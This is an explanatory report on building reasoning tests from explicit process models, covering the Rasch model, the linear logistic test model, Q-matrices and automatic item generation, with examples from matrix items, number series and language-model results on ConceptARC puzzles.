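# Building reasoning tests from explicit models of the solution process

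## What it means to test a claim about how a solver reasons

Psychometrics is the study of how to measure abilities and other mental traits, mostly with tests. Researchers usually want to find out how much of an ability someone has. A smaller line of work, begun in the early 1970s, looks at how people arrive at their answers. A researcher writes down the steps that people seem to take, builds test questions that require those steps in known amounts, and checks whether the steps explain which questions are hard. Researchers could apply the same method to language models, whose answers are easy to collect but whose ways of reaching them are disputed.

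An item is one test question with a scorable answer. A solver is the person or language model that answers the items. Two solvers can reach the same answers in different ways. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, describe a case from ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after some change, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. On one puzzle, a human participant and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 both answered correctly but wrote different rules. The human's rule was to pick the colour in the middle. Claude received the grid as numbers, with one number per colour, and its rule was to take the numbers that occur least often, sort them in ascending order and return the second smallest.

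Suppose the task is to name the middle colour in a row of three. One solver picks the colour by position, and another sorts the colours' numeric codes and picks the second smallest. If the codes are 2, 5, 8, both solvers return 5. If the row is reordered to 5, 2, 8, the correct answer is 2, but the sorting solver still returns 5. A test made up only of rows in ascending order could not separate the two solvers, however many rows it had, because both would score 100 percent.

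Similar whole-test scores can also hide differences in how solvers reason. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, solved 75.6 percent of the 480 ConceptARC puzzles when it worked from text with programming tools, and human participants solved 73 percent. Beger and colleagues then read the rules given with the correct answers. About 27 percent of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7 percent of the humans'. The comparison is imperfect because the humans saw pictures while o3 saw numbers, and because roughly 19 percent of the human rules given with correct answers were too vague or incomplete to classify. Rule and answer agreed in over 90 percent of the cases the team examined, which makes the rule a reasonable clue to the procedure. But the written rule is itself an output, so this agreement does not prove that the rule produced the answer.

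### Ability and difficulty

A raw score mixes up how good the solver is and how hard the items were. Psychometricians separate the two by giving each solver a number, the ability, and each item a number, the difficulty, on one common scale. The simplest way to do this is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. Write θ for the solver's ability and β for the item's difficulty. The formula, which Baghaei and Kubinger (2015), in *Linear Logistic Test Modeling with R*, give with other letters, is then:

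P(correct) = exp(θ − β) / (1 + exp(θ − β))

A solver of ability θ = 1 who meets an item of difficulty β = 0 has a gap θ − β of 1. Since exp(1) is about 2.72, the probability of a correct answer is 2.72 / 3.72, or about 0.73. For the same solver, the probability falls to 0.5 on an item of difficulty 1 and to about 0.27 on an item of difficulty 2. The gap is also the log-odds of a correct answer, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the chance of being right and the chance of being wrong. The probability depends only on the gap, so the zero point of the scale is a convention.

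Nothing in the formula represents how the solver reached the answer. The Rasch model even ignores some of the evidence in the answers themselves, because solvers who take the same items and get the same number right receive the same ability estimate, no matter which items they got right. The Abstract Reasoning Test provides an example. It consists of matrix items, which are common in intelligence tests. The solver sees a three-by-three grid of figures with one missing and has to work out the rules that run along the rows and columns. Yang and Embretson, in *Construct Validity and Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment*, pick out four items that call for different rules and tabulate the answers of 818 young adults. Exactly two of the four items were solved by 227 people, and a Rasch analysis of these items would give them all the same ability estimate. Yet they solved different pairs. Of the 227,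 115 solved the item with a steady progression and the item in which three shapes each appear once in every row and column. Another 67 solved the progression item and an item in which figures add up or cancel out. The remaining 45 were spread over the four other possible pairs.

The differences between these people showed in their results, because they succeeded on different items. The two solvers of the colour puzzle are harder to distinguish. They give the same answer to every item with rows like 2, 5, 8, so no statistical model could tell them apart without a different kind of item.

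### Construct validity and its two parts

A construct is the trait or ability that a test is meant to measure, such as reasoning. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support the inferences that people draw from the test's scores. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) gave the classic account of this idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, and it guided ability testing for decades. In *Measuring Human Intelligence with Artificial Intelligence*, the American psychologist Susan Embretson points out that data on a test's construct validity could accumulate only once the test existed, so they gave no guidance on how to design it.

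In 1983 Embretson divided construct validity in two. *Construct representation* concerns the processes, strategies and knowledge that produce the answers. Researchers study it by changing a feature of the items that should make one step harder, then checking whether solvers do worse, or take longer, in the way the theory predicts. *Nomothetic span* concerns how test scores relate to other measures, such as school grades or scores on another reasoning test. Researchers study it by correlating test scores with those measures across many people. Messick (1994), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, counted construct representation among the fundamental features of construct validity and tied it to breaking a task down into its component processes.

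A test can do well on one part and badly on the other. Yang and Embretson give the example of quantitative reasoning items that people solve mainly by using information in the wrong answer options. Scores on such a test might well correlate with school grades, since people who are good at exams tend to be good at exam tricks too. But the scores would not support the claim that the test measures reasoning from the problem to the answer. Still, Embretson expects the two parts to be connected. A matrix test without abstract rules would mostly draw on working memory, so its scores should correlate with fewer other measures than scores on a test that needs both working memory and abstraction.

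AI researchers have since adopted the concept for evaluation. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) treats construct validity as key for benchmarks of abstract abilities such as reasoning. Its background survey covers kinds of validity that concern whether a test looks right, covers the right content, resembles real use and correlates with the right things. The survey has no separate entry for the steps behind an answer, which are what matter for a claim about procedure.

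### Process models, radicals and incidentals

To study construct representation, a researcher needs a theory specific enough that evidence could show it to be wrong. A *process model* is an explicit statement of the steps a solver takes to reach the answer, and each step is an *operation*. For matrix items, Embretson started from a theory that Carpenter, Just and Shell published in 1990. In their account, the solver works out which figures correspond to each other and then looks for the rules one at a time, where inferring each rule is one operation. The solver tries simple rules before complex ones and keeps track of the results.

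Embretson's sample item needs three rules. An X changes in width across the rows and in boldness down the columns, and each of the outer shapes around it appears exactly once in every row and column. The last rule is demanding because, according to the theory, solvers try simpler kinds first and have more to hold in mind by the time they reach it. The process model therefore gives a testable prediction that items with more rules, or with rules from later in the order, should be harder. Carpenter, Just and Shell had other support for their theory, including a computer simulation, eye tracking and experiments.

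A *radical* is an item feature that should change difficulty because it changes the operations needed, such as the number of rules in a matrix item. An *incidental* is a surface feature that should not affect difficulty, such as whether the shapes are triangles or diamonds. The same distinction applies to school arithmetic. An item might ask how much change Ana gets when she buys three pens at 2 euros each and pays with a 10-euro note. Changing Ana's name to Ben leaves the item equally hard, which is why Baghaei and Kubinger use the names in word problems as their example of incidentals. A half-price discount is a radical because it gives the solver one more operation to carry out. Gierl, Zhou and Alves explain in *Developing a Taxonomy of Item Model Types to Promote Assessment Engineering* that a test writer who changes only incidentals gets interchangeable versions of one item, and needs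 to change at least one radical to get items of different difficulty.

Both labels express an expectation. *Automatic Item Generation Measurement Models Respecting the Stochastic Sampling Space* (2026), for example, defines incidentals as features "assumed not to influence" difficulty. The expectation also depends on the solver's procedure. In the row of colours, the choice of colours is incidental if the solver picks the middle square, but it determines whether the answer is right if the solver sorts the colour codes. Beger and colleagues found a case of this in a puzzle whose intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rule that sorted the objects by size, broke ties by colour code and removed the first two. The designers had meant the codes to be arbitrary, so this rule fitted all the worked examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.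 When an incidental affects the scores like this, the process model is wrong, or at least incomplete, for that solver.

The idea of testing a theory of solution steps through item difficulties is about fifty years old. In 1972 Scheiblechner took item difficulties that had already been estimated and regressed them on the operations he thought the items needed. In 1973 Fischer built the decomposition into the Rasch model itself, so that the difficulty of each operation is estimated directly from the answers. In his linear logistic test model (LLTM), an item's difficulty is a weighted sum of the difficulties of its operations. Fischer applied it to a calculus test of 29 items, with eight operations such as the product rule and the quotient rule. According to Baghaei and Kubinger, the item difficulties he rebuilt from these operations correlated 0.87 with the ones from the ordinary Rasch model.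 The eight operations therefore explain about three quarters of the variance in item difficulty, which is a good result for so few parameters but leaves about a quarter unexplained.

In 1998, Embretson made the process model the starting point of test design. Researchers write new items because the features of existing ones tend to be correlated. In existing matrix tests, for example, the way objects are displayed, such as one on top of another, is correlated with the number of rules. If items with overlaid objects are hard, it is difficult to tell whether the display or the number of rules makes them so. A researcher who writes new items can combine every display with every number of rules and separate their effects.

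### Performance, ability and procedure

People who discuss language models often fail to distinguish three claims. The first is that a model solves particular items. The second is that it has a particular ability, which goes further because it also covers items that nobody has asked yet. The third, a *process claim*, is that the model uses a particular procedure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, which moves from the first claim to the second without an argument.

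Inferring how a solver reasons from its test results can mislead in both directions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a child may fail a test of whether she understands that other people can hold false beliefs because the question confused her. Similarly, a language model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions may fail to answer in the required format but still assign the higher probability to the right answer. Beger and colleagues found a similar gap when they gave o3 the puzzles as pictures. It wrote the intended rule for 40.0 percent of them but produced the correct grid for only 29.2 percent.

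Even a claim about performance depends on what counts as solving a puzzle. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,600 new puzzles. Each has ten test grids instead of the three in the original ConceptARC, partly to catch solvers that exploit colours or arrangements. The best language model they tested got 63 percent of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24 percent of the puzzles.

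The step from ability to procedure is just as uncertain. Language models often fail in ways that people do not, and *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) takes this as a sign that similar performance need not come from similar mechanisms. A more general difficulty also applies to tests of people. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a measurement model of differences between people does not by itself support causal conclusions about what goes on inside one person. To support them, the model has to represent processes at the level of the individual. This objection applies to the LLTM, which explains why some items are harder than others for a group of solvers. If half the group used one procedure and half another, the averages might look orderly without describing any individual solver.

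A single language model can also use a mixture of procedures. Beger and colleagues ran three models three times each on 48 test grids, and a model's written rule fell in the same category all three times in only about 55 percent of the cases they could compare. A claim about how a language model reasons may therefore have to cover how often it uses each of several procedures.

The rest of this report is about process claims. They are harder to establish than claims about scores but more informative, because they predict how a solver will respond to items on which different procedures give different answers, such as the row 5, 2, 8.

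The researcher first turns the process model into a Q-matrix, a table that lists which operations each item needs and how often, and then builds items to match it, fixing the radicals and letting the incidentals vary. Once solvers have answered the items, the researcher fits the LLTM and compares the difficulties it reproduces with those the Rasch model estimates freely. If they agree, the researcher writes down rival procedures that could have produced the same difficulties and finds items on which those procedures predict different results. They then check whether the item features call up the intended steps, whether the pattern holds for other solvers and, with a language model, whether evidence from inside the network supports the same conclusion. The researcher should write the Q-matrix before collecting answers, because someone who tries several tables and keeps the one that fits best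 may have fitted the quirks of one sample. Baghaei and Kubinger insist on testing such a result on an independent sample before accepting it.

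## Turning a theory of solution steps into a table of item features

Researchers usually develop a process model by watching people solve a task, guessing the steps they take, and checking that guess against other evidence. Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990), in *What One Intelligence Test Measures*, did this for the Raven Advanced Progressive Matrices, a hard matrix test for adults. John Raven had no such theory when he built the test. He based its items on six kinds of pattern and ranked their difficulty by intuition. For later editions, items were selected and ordered by how many people got them wrong.

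### Finding what belongs together, and keeping track

Carpenter and colleagues studied 34 of the items and found that five kinds of rule covered all but two of them. A feature can stay constant along a row, or it can change by steady steps, such as one, two and three black squares (a progression). The figures in two cells can be added or subtracted to give the figure in the third. Three values, such as a diamond, a square and a triangle, can each appear once in a row (a distribution of three). In the most abstract kind, a figure appears in two cells of the row and is missing from the third (a distribution of two).

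Before solvers can infer a rule, they have to decide which figures it applies to, a step Carpenter and colleagues call correspondence finding. People tend to start by matching figures with the same name, which often works. But in one item, whose cells contain rectangles, curves and straight lines, matching rectangles with rectangles doesn't reveal a rule. The rules apply to figures grouped by orientation. The three cells in a row contain one, two and three horizontal figures, and each cell uses a different shape for them. The vertical figures follow the same two rules. A solver who started by matching names has to give up that pairing and try another.

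The other process is goal management. The solver splits the item into subgoals, such as explaining the shapes and then the shading, and has to remember which ones are done and what they yielded. In this account, extra rules make an item harder mostly because the solver has more to keep track of.

### How good the evidence is

Twelve students solved the 34 items while talking aloud, and a device tracked their eyes. On items with two distribution-of-three rules, they stated the first rule after about 10 seconds and the second about 10 seconds later. With three such rules, the average gap between statements was about 24 seconds. Their eyes swept along a row or column about 7 times on items with one rule, 11 times with two and 25 times with three. On items with more rules, they also compared pairs of cells more often, but each bout of comparison lasted about as long. These results fit a solver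 who finds one rule at a time through many small comparisons. But the eye-movement figures for three rules come from only five recordings, and the analysis covers only correct answers by the better-scoring students.

To test goal management, Carpenter and colleagues used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. They taught 45 students a fixed strategy, so that the students had little to discover and mainly had to keep track of nested subgoals. Errors on the puzzle correlated 0.77 with errors on Raven's test. People's Raven scores from two sittings correlate about as strongly, so this result leaves little for correspondence finding to explain. Carpenter and colleagues reply that the puzzle also requires some abstraction, which may be right but would make it a less pure measure of goal management.

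They also wrote the theory as two computer programs. FAIRAVEN solved 23 of the 34 items, the same as the median student. BETTERAVEN solved all but the two unclassifiable ones. It could match a figure with an empty place, included the distribution-of-two rule, and had a component that set goals and backed out of failed attempts. When the researchers limited the number of rules it could handle while still keeping track of its goals, it solved 11 fewer items with a limit of three rules, 8 fewer with four and 4 fewer with five.

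A working program proves that the proposed steps are enough to produce the answers, but people might still use different ones. BETTERAVEN, for example, took about as long per rule on items with three rules as on items with two, whereas the students took longer per rule on the three-rule items. The theory would also lead us to expect a stronger link between working memory and success on items with more rules, but later studies of people, reviewed by Preuß and Preckel (2025) in *Using Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Evaluate the Two-Process Theory of Matrix Reasoning*, have not consistently found this.

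### From processes to features that can be scored

The researcher needs visible item features that should make each process harder, because the amount of goal management an item requires cannot be observed directly. Embretson used the number of rules in an item to represent goal management, and abstraction to represent correspondence finding. An item counts as abstract if its figures do not correspond directly, for instance because some cells have an empty place where a figure should be.

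She then added three features for encoding, the step of taking in what the figures are. In overlay, figures lie on top of one another; in fusion, they merge into one; and in distortion, a shape is bent or stretched so that it looks less like its counterparts. Carpenter and colleagues had left encoding out, since their programs received written descriptions of the figures, and argued that it was not a main source of differences between people. But the LLTM is used to explain differences between items, and a step that everyone finds equally hard can still make one item harder than another. The encoding features mattered less than the rules in Embretson's data.

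Her scores show why the choice of items matters. Item 254 has three rules and item 406 has four. Both have an overlay, and they match on her other features, so the difference in difficulty between them should come from the extra rule. Item 423 also has four rules, but it is abstract and has no overlay. If it is harder than item 406, the difference could come from the abstraction, the missing overlay or both.

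Embretson also tried replacing the number and abstractness of the rules with a measure she called memory load. BETTERAVEN tries rules in a fixed order: constant, progression, distribution of three, addition or subtraction, distribution of two. If people do the same, a rule late in the order should be more demanding, so Embretson gave each rule a level and summed the levels in each item. If the levels run from 1 to 5 in BETTERAVEN's order, an item with one progression and one distribution of three has a load of 2 + 3 = 5, and an item with two distributions of three has a load of 6.

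Evidence supports only parts of that order. Jan Maarten Schraagen, working in the same laboratory, made pairs of items that swapped which figures followed which rule, so that eye-catching figures could not explain which rule people found first. In 83 percent of 86 observations, people found the progression before the distribution of two. Carpenter and colleagues placed addition before the distribution of two on logical grounds, because addition accounts for more of the figures in a row. The program needed a complete order, so they filled in the rest.

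The two measures predicted the difficulty of Raven's items about equally well. Combined with the encoding features, the number and abstractness of rules gave predictions that correlated 0.79 with difficulty, and memory load gave predictions that correlated 0.81. This difference is too small to support the idea that people try the rules in order.

### A small Q-matrix

Carpenter and colleagues list the rules in each Raven item they studied and the share of people who got it wrong in two experiments. Five of these items are enough for a small Q-matrix with two operations, inferring a progression and a distribution of three. The table omits constant rules, which hardly affected the error rates. Memory load is coded with the levels 2 and 3 from above. The last two columns contain results and are not part of the Q-matrix.

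| Raven item (Set II) | Progression | Distribution of three | Memory load | Errors, 12 students | Errors, 22 students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 8% | 9% |
| 17 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 17% | 23% |
| 26 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 50% | 67% |
| 27 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 42% | 36% |
| 29 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 75% | 95% |

Item 14 needs one progression and no other rule, so its row is 1, 0. Item 17 needs one distribution of three. Item 26 combines the two and is the most useful item in the table, because comparing it with item 14 isolates the difficulty added by a distribution of three, and comparing it with item 17 does the same for a progression. Items 27 and 29 repeat the distribution rule, once for each feature that follows it.

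Errors broadly rise with the number of rules, but not evenly. Among the 22 students, the error rate was 23 percent with one distribution rule, 36 percent with two and 95 percent with three. Item 26 was also harder than item 27, although both have two rules and item 27 has the higher memory load. Misleading correspondences between figures may be part of the reason. Carpenter and colleagues report them in at least some of the items that mix rule types and at least some of those with three distribution rules. FAIRAVEN, which could not undo a wrong pairing, solved item 27 but failed items 26 and 29. The table therefore probably needs another column for items whose figures are hard to match.

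These five items could not settle the matter, because the hard-to-match ones may also have more rules or a mix of rules. In a research report for the testing organisation ACT, Nichols describes a similar experience with figural analogies from a standardised test. Nichols tried to code the items for a process analysis, found that they had not been designed to show how people solved them, and wrote new ones from a model of the solution steps.

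Coding an item can also involve a judgement about how the solver sees it. In a row of arrows pointing to 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, one person sees three directions that each appear once, while another sees an arrow turning by 120 degrees. Both get the right answer. On 21 of the 34 items, some students listed values like this and others described a change from cell to cell. Those who described a change were wrong 31 percent of the time on these items, compared with 53 percent for those who listed values. Where an item allowed several rules, Carpenter and colleagues coded the one that the highest scorers mentioned most often, so their table describes good solvers better than weak ones.

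### What makes a Q-matrix usable

An operation that every item needs equally often cannot be estimated. Suppose taking in the figures adds 0.7 units to the difficulty of every item. Raising all the difficulties and abilities by 0.7 leaves every gap between ability and difficulty unchanged, so the 0.7 cannot be recovered from the answers. Baghaei and Kubinger advise removing such operations from the table. An LLTM therefore cannot test every part of a theory. For example, Carpenter and colleagues found that everyone worked through small comparisons on every item. If items did not differ in how many comparisons they needed, an LLTM could not confirm this finding.

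The operations also have to overlap, with some items needing more than one. Baghaei and Kubinger describe a test of 20 items in four blocks of five, where each block needs one operation that no other block needs. The answers can only be used to estimate how much harder one block is than another, and three such differences are too few to determine the difficulty of four operations. One item that needs both operations 1 and 2 would link their blocks, because comparing it with an item that needs only operation 1 gives the difficulty of operation 2.

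The same problem appears when one column can be computed from others. A table with columns for progressions, distributions of three, and the total of both has no unique solution, because the researcher could move any amount of difficulty from the total to the two separate columns.

There must be fewer operations than items, so five items allow at most four. In practice, four is far too many, because with four independent columns the LLTM could reproduce any difficulties the five items had, and a perfect fit would not be evidence for the theory. Model fit is a stricter test of the theory when there are many items and few operations.

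Each operation should also appear in several items. In the table above, only items 14 and 26 need a progression, so anything odd about item 26 would distort the estimated difficulty of progressions. Baghaei and Kubinger cite a simulation by Baker in which wrong entries in a Q-matrix distorted the estimates more when most of the matrix was zeros. They recommend that several experts agree on the entries, though this gives little protection if the experts all share the same mistaken theory.

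### Counting an operation or noting its presence

The entry for item 29 is 3 because the solver has to infer three distribution rules. The researcher could instead enter 1 to show only that the operation occurs. For his calculus test, Fischer first counted how often each item needed each operation, but some operations came out with negative difficulties, which taken literally would mean that each further use of them made an item easier.

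Fischer noticed that the trouble came from operations that many items needed more than once. He suggested that a student who has mastered a rule can apply it three times in an item as easily as once. If the first use adds 1 unit of difficulty and later uses add none, the rule adds 1 unit to an item whether it is used one, two or three times, whereas counting every use would add 1, 2 or 3 units. Fischer recoded the table with only zeros and ones, and all the difficulties became positive. However, he made this change after seeing the problem, and Kubinger later found that counts fitted and gave positive difficulties.

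Whether to record only that an item uses an operation or to count the uses depends on why the operation is hard. If students fail because they don't know the product rule, difficulty should depend on whether an item uses the rule, not on how many times. If they know the rule but make slips, every use is another chance for error. Under the theory for matrix items, each additional rule adds to what the solver must keep track of, so counts are the natural choice. Coding only presence would give items 17, 27 and 29 the same row, although their error rates among the 12 students were 17, 42 and 75 percent.

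A researcher who does not know which account is right can use two columns. One records whether the operation occurs, and the other records how many further times it occurs. Items 17, 27 and 29 would then have the entries (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2). If repeating the operation adds no difficulty, the estimate for the second column should be close to zero. If every use adds the same difficulty, the two estimates should be about equal. Estimating the extra column requires more items.

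### When the solver is a language model

Much of the theory of matrix items rests on the limits of human working memory, which a language model may not share. A model that writes a reasoning trace can record each rule as it finds it and reread it later. Items with more rules may still be harder for the model, because each rule is another chance for a mistake. A positive basic parameter for the number of rules would therefore not show that the model has trouble keeping track of goals. Memory load has even less support, because the evidence for the order of the rules comes from people.

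The encoding features depend on how the model receives the item. If it gets a written description of each cell, much as FAIRAVEN did, there may be no overlay or fusion to deal with. If it gets a grid of numbers, it must first identify which numbers form an object, a step that people looking at a picture barely notice. The process model therefore has to include the input format.

A language model's reasoning trace is a good place to find candidate operations, but writing the trace may change how the model solves the items. Carpenter and colleagues checked whether talking aloud and eye tracking had changed how their students worked by giving the test to 19 other students without either. Error rates across items correlated 0.93 between the two groups. A researcher can make the same check on a language model by comparing which items it fails with and without a written trace. If the pattern changes,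 a process model based on the traces describes only how the language model works when it writes them.

Candidate operations can also come from algorithms. For example, the school method for adding two numbers involves carrying, so one feature could be the number of carries. The sum 341 + 256 has none, and 250 + 250 has one. But a language model might instead recall sums that were common in its training text. That text probably included 250 + 250 far more often than 341 + 256, so the sum with the carry should be easier for a model that relies on recall. Although frequency is not a step, the table can include a column for how common each sum is.

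Tokenization could be another column. A language model reads text in chunks called tokens, and a long number may be one token or several. If the tokens of two numbers do not line up by place value, the model may need extra steps that a person adding on paper does not. Two models with different tokenizers could therefore need different Q-matrices for the same items.

### Writing a rival before writing the items

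Many sources of difficulty are plausible, so a researcher should write down at least two process models, each with its own table, before writing any items. Otherwise a good fit may only mean that no other theory was tested. Matrix items already have a rival model, because lower-scoring people sometimes turn to the answer options early and eliminate the ones that look wrong. In Carpenter and colleagues' sample item, the answer must contain a square, and only three of the eight options contain a square and a line. A solver who finds just that rule has a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. For this solver, difficulty depends on how many options each rule removes, and Embretson's scheme has no column for that.

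The better of two tables may still be poor. Stiff (2025), in *Cognitive psychometric modelling of students' mathematics performance*, applied the LLTM to mathematics items from TIMSS, an international school survey. One table used the topics and cognitive processes in the survey's official framework, and the other used attributes from earlier research. The second table explained item difficulty better, but neither explained individual students' performance when Stiff used them to work out which skills each student had mastered. Stiff attributes this partly to the items, which covered too broad a range of content for the number each student answered.

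Once both tables are written, the researcher can check whether the planned items would distinguish between the two theories. If items with more rules always have answer options that take more rules to eliminate, the two theories predict nearly the same order of difficulty. The researcher then has to change the options or the rules before giving the test, because no later analysis of the answers could separate the theories.

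## Generating the items from the table

Many different items can fit the same row of a Q-matrix. Test developers have two main ways of producing items in bulk, and their choice affects what they can conclude from the answers.

### Copying an item or building one from a theory

The quicker way is to clone an item that has already worked well. Gierl and Lai (2013) explain the method in *Using Automated Processes to Generate Test Items*. The test writer marks the parts of the item that can change, such as a patient's age in a medical question, and a computer fills them in from lists. One such template can produce thousands of items. This is appealing because each item written by hand costs 1,500 to 2,500 dollars, according to an estimate Gierl and Lai cite.

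Cloning can work well for measuring ability, even if nobody knows why the original items are hard. Embretson describes a study in which Bejar and colleagues cloned quantitative items from the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. Clones of the same item were about equally hard, and scores based on the clones correlated with people's real GRE scores about as strongly as two real GRE tests correlate with each other.

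In strong-theory generation, the researcher uses the process model to choose the items' features, then varies the radicals and checks whether difficulty changes as the model predicts. Clones can't provide this evidence because their radicals are held fixed. They can only show whether a supposed incidental affects difficulty. But strong-theory generation needs a suitable theory, and Sonnleitner, Bernard and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Cognitive Item Models for Fair and Theory-Grounded Automatic Item Generation*, point out that for many school competencies theories are missing, underdeveloped or too fine-grained, which is one reason the field has drifted towards cloning.

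### Structures and replicates

Embretson's procedure begins by crossing the features that occur together in existing tests. Suppose a researcher wants items with one, two or three rules, overlaid or separate figures, and abstract or direct correspondences. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, and the test includes all of them.

Each combination becomes an item structure, which fixes the radicals and the arrangement of the objects. A program then picks the objects at random. If the structure has one, two and three copies of a figure along each row, one item may use stars and another arrows. Items made from the same structure are its replicates.

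Embretson's bank had 150 items, with five replicates of each of 30 structures. She kept the display the same within each structure and, as far as possible, gave the wrong options the same relationship to the right answer throughout the bank.

The process model predicts the same difficulty for all replicates of a structure because solving them requires the same operations. If the replicates differ in difficulty by more than sampling error, something outside the model is affecting their difficulty. With only one item per structure, a researcher could not tell whether an item was hard because of its rules or because of its particular shapes.

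Embretson later fitted several statistical models to the answers on 90 of these items, three per structure. The simplest model treated all items as equally hard and equally good at separating strong solvers from weak ones, and the most detailed gave every item its own values for both. She reports each model's likelihood, which measures how probable the model makes the observed answers. By this measure, a model with separate values for each structure achieved about 88 percent of the improvement between these two extremes, and a model that used only the features in the process model achieved about 48 percent. The first had 60 parameters and the second had 12, and a model with more parameters always fits at least as well, but the gap was far too large to be chance. The random objects therefore behaved much as incidentals should, while the process model left out a good deal of what made some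 structures harder than others.

The display never varied within a structure, so it could have accounted for some of the difficulty that the model did not explain. Diehl and Embretson then crossed eight structures with eight combinations of perceptual features. The features again affected difficulty much less than the rules did.

Even an incomplete model can predict the difficulty of items that nobody has answered yet. In Embretson's estimates, each rule adds 0.715 units of difficulty. For items with direct correspondences and no fused or distorted figures, the predicted difficulty is about 0 with three rules and 0.72 with four. An abstract correspondence adds another 0.784.

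### A generator for number series

Loe, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models*, published enough detail to follow the whole process. Their items ask for the next number or numbers in a series. They proposed five operations, which they call cognitive operators:

- *Succession*: seeing that each number follows from the one before, as in 1 2 3 4.
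- *Parallel sequences*: noticing that two series are interleaved.
- *Clusters*: noticing that the numbers belong in groups.
- *Constant step*: finding an arithmetic step that stays the same, as in 2 4 6 8.
- *Changing step*: finding a step that itself changes, as in 1 2 4 7 11.

They combined these operations into 13 item models, which correspond to item structures. Two of the models produced series that were too easy for adults, such as 10 20 30 40. They selected five generated items from each of the other 11 and gave these 55 items to 570 people online, in two overlapping test forms. They then dropped six items whose difficulty differed between subgroups, leaving 49. The table covers eight of the 11 item models, with the answers in brackets.

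| Item model | Example | Operations | Difficulty from the LLTM | Difficulties from the Rasch model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 2 4 8 16 (32) | succession, constant step | −2.46 | −2.86 to −2.06 |
| 4 | 1 10 2 20 3 30 (4) (40) | parallel | −3.24 | −3.80 to −2.72 |
| 5 | 2 7 4 14 8 28 16 (56) (32) | parallel, constant step | −0.59 | −0.91 to −0.19, and one at 3.80 |
| 6 | 2 4 7 11 16 (22) | succession, changing step | −1.36 | −1.83 to 0.16 |
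| 8 | 1 3 8 10 207 (209) | clusters, constant step | 0.01 | 0.18 to 0.85 |
| 9 | 1 1 2 3 5 8 (13) | succession, clusters, constant step | −0.33 | −1.50 to −0.50 |
| 11 | 1 7 14 20 40 46 (92) (98) | succession, clusters, constant step | −0.33 | 0.11 to 1.62 |
| 12 | 1 22 44 2 66 88 3 110 (132) (4) | parallel, clusters, constant step | 1.54 | 1.76 to 4.01 |

In the LLTM, an item with none of the operations would have a difficulty of −4.77. Parallel sequences add 1.53, clusters 2.13, a constant step 2.65 and a changing step 3.76, while succession subtracts 0.35. (The paper reports easiness, so its signs are reversed.) Item model 5 needs parallel sequences and a constant step, so its difficulty is −4.77 + 1.53 + 2.65 = −0.59. Item model 12 also needs clusters, so its difficulty is 1.54. Across the 49 items, these difficulties correlated 0.83 with those from the Rasch model, so the five operations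 explain about 69 percent of the variance in the Rasch difficulties.

Loe and colleagues also fitted a second LLTM, in which each item's difficulty can deviate randomly from the prediction. The standard deviation was 1.01 units. This is large, because a solver with a 50 percent chance of success on an item of the predicted difficulty has only a 27 percent chance if the item is one unit harder. The operations kept the same order of difficulty, with estimates of 1.83 for parallel sequences, 2.25 for clusters, 3.09 for a constant step and 4.28 for a changing step. But the estimates became much less certain. The standard error for parallel sequences rose from 0.07 to 0.59, and the effect of succession was no longer distinguishable from zero.

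This is partly because the operations are not fully crossed. Every tested item needs either succession or parallel sequences, except the four remaining items from item model 8, so the evidence on how much either operation adds rests on those four. Every item also needs a constant or a changing step, except the three remaining items from item model 4. The Q-matrix uses 8 of the 32 possible combinations of operations, and Loe and colleagues recommend adding more.

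The replicates also exposed gaps in the theory. A person of ability 0 would solve each of four items from item model 5 between 55 and 71 percent of the time, but would solve the fifth only about 2 percent of the time. Loe and colleagues think the fifth was harder because one of its interleaved series was multiplied by 2 and the other by 3, while the other four items used 2 for both. They had not controlled the arithmetic because they did not expect it to matter much.

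Item models 9 and 11 have identical rows in the Q-matrix, yet all five items of model 11 were harder than all five of model 9. In model 9, each number is the sum of the two before it, as in the Fibonacci series. Some people may have recognised the pattern and recalled the series, which is a different procedure from working it out. Scores on the number series also correlated with scores on a general ability test, but we can't tell from that correlation which operation is missing from the table.

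### Cover stories in school mathematics

Sonnleitner and colleagues tested supposed incidentals on a much larger scale. They wrote 48 item models for Grades 1, 3 and 5 and generated 612 items, mostly based on pictures. Random samples of pupils answered the items as part of Luxembourg's school monitoring, which covered 35,058 pupils over two years. In one item model, children put objects in order of size. Descending order was a radical, because it goes against the habit of counting upwards. The cover story, meaning the objects and setting shown in the picture, was supposed to be incidental.

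The team counted an item as explained if giving it the same difficulty value as other items with the same features did not significantly worsen the fit. When the results for each grade are added up, 80 percent of the 360 items on numbers and 54 percent of the 252 items on shapes met this criterion. The paper's overall figures of 82 and just under 65 percent are averages over item models. This is a lenient test of the process models, because the features included the cover story wherever it turned out to affect difficulty.

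The cover story often affected how hard an item was. Among the number models where the team varied the story, it did so in 6 of 7 in Grade 1, 7 of 8 in Grade 3 and 2 of 8 in Grade 5. Among the shape models, the share fell from half in Grade 1 to a quarter in Grade 5. The team found no pattern in which stories made items harder, so a test writer could hardly have predicted the effects.

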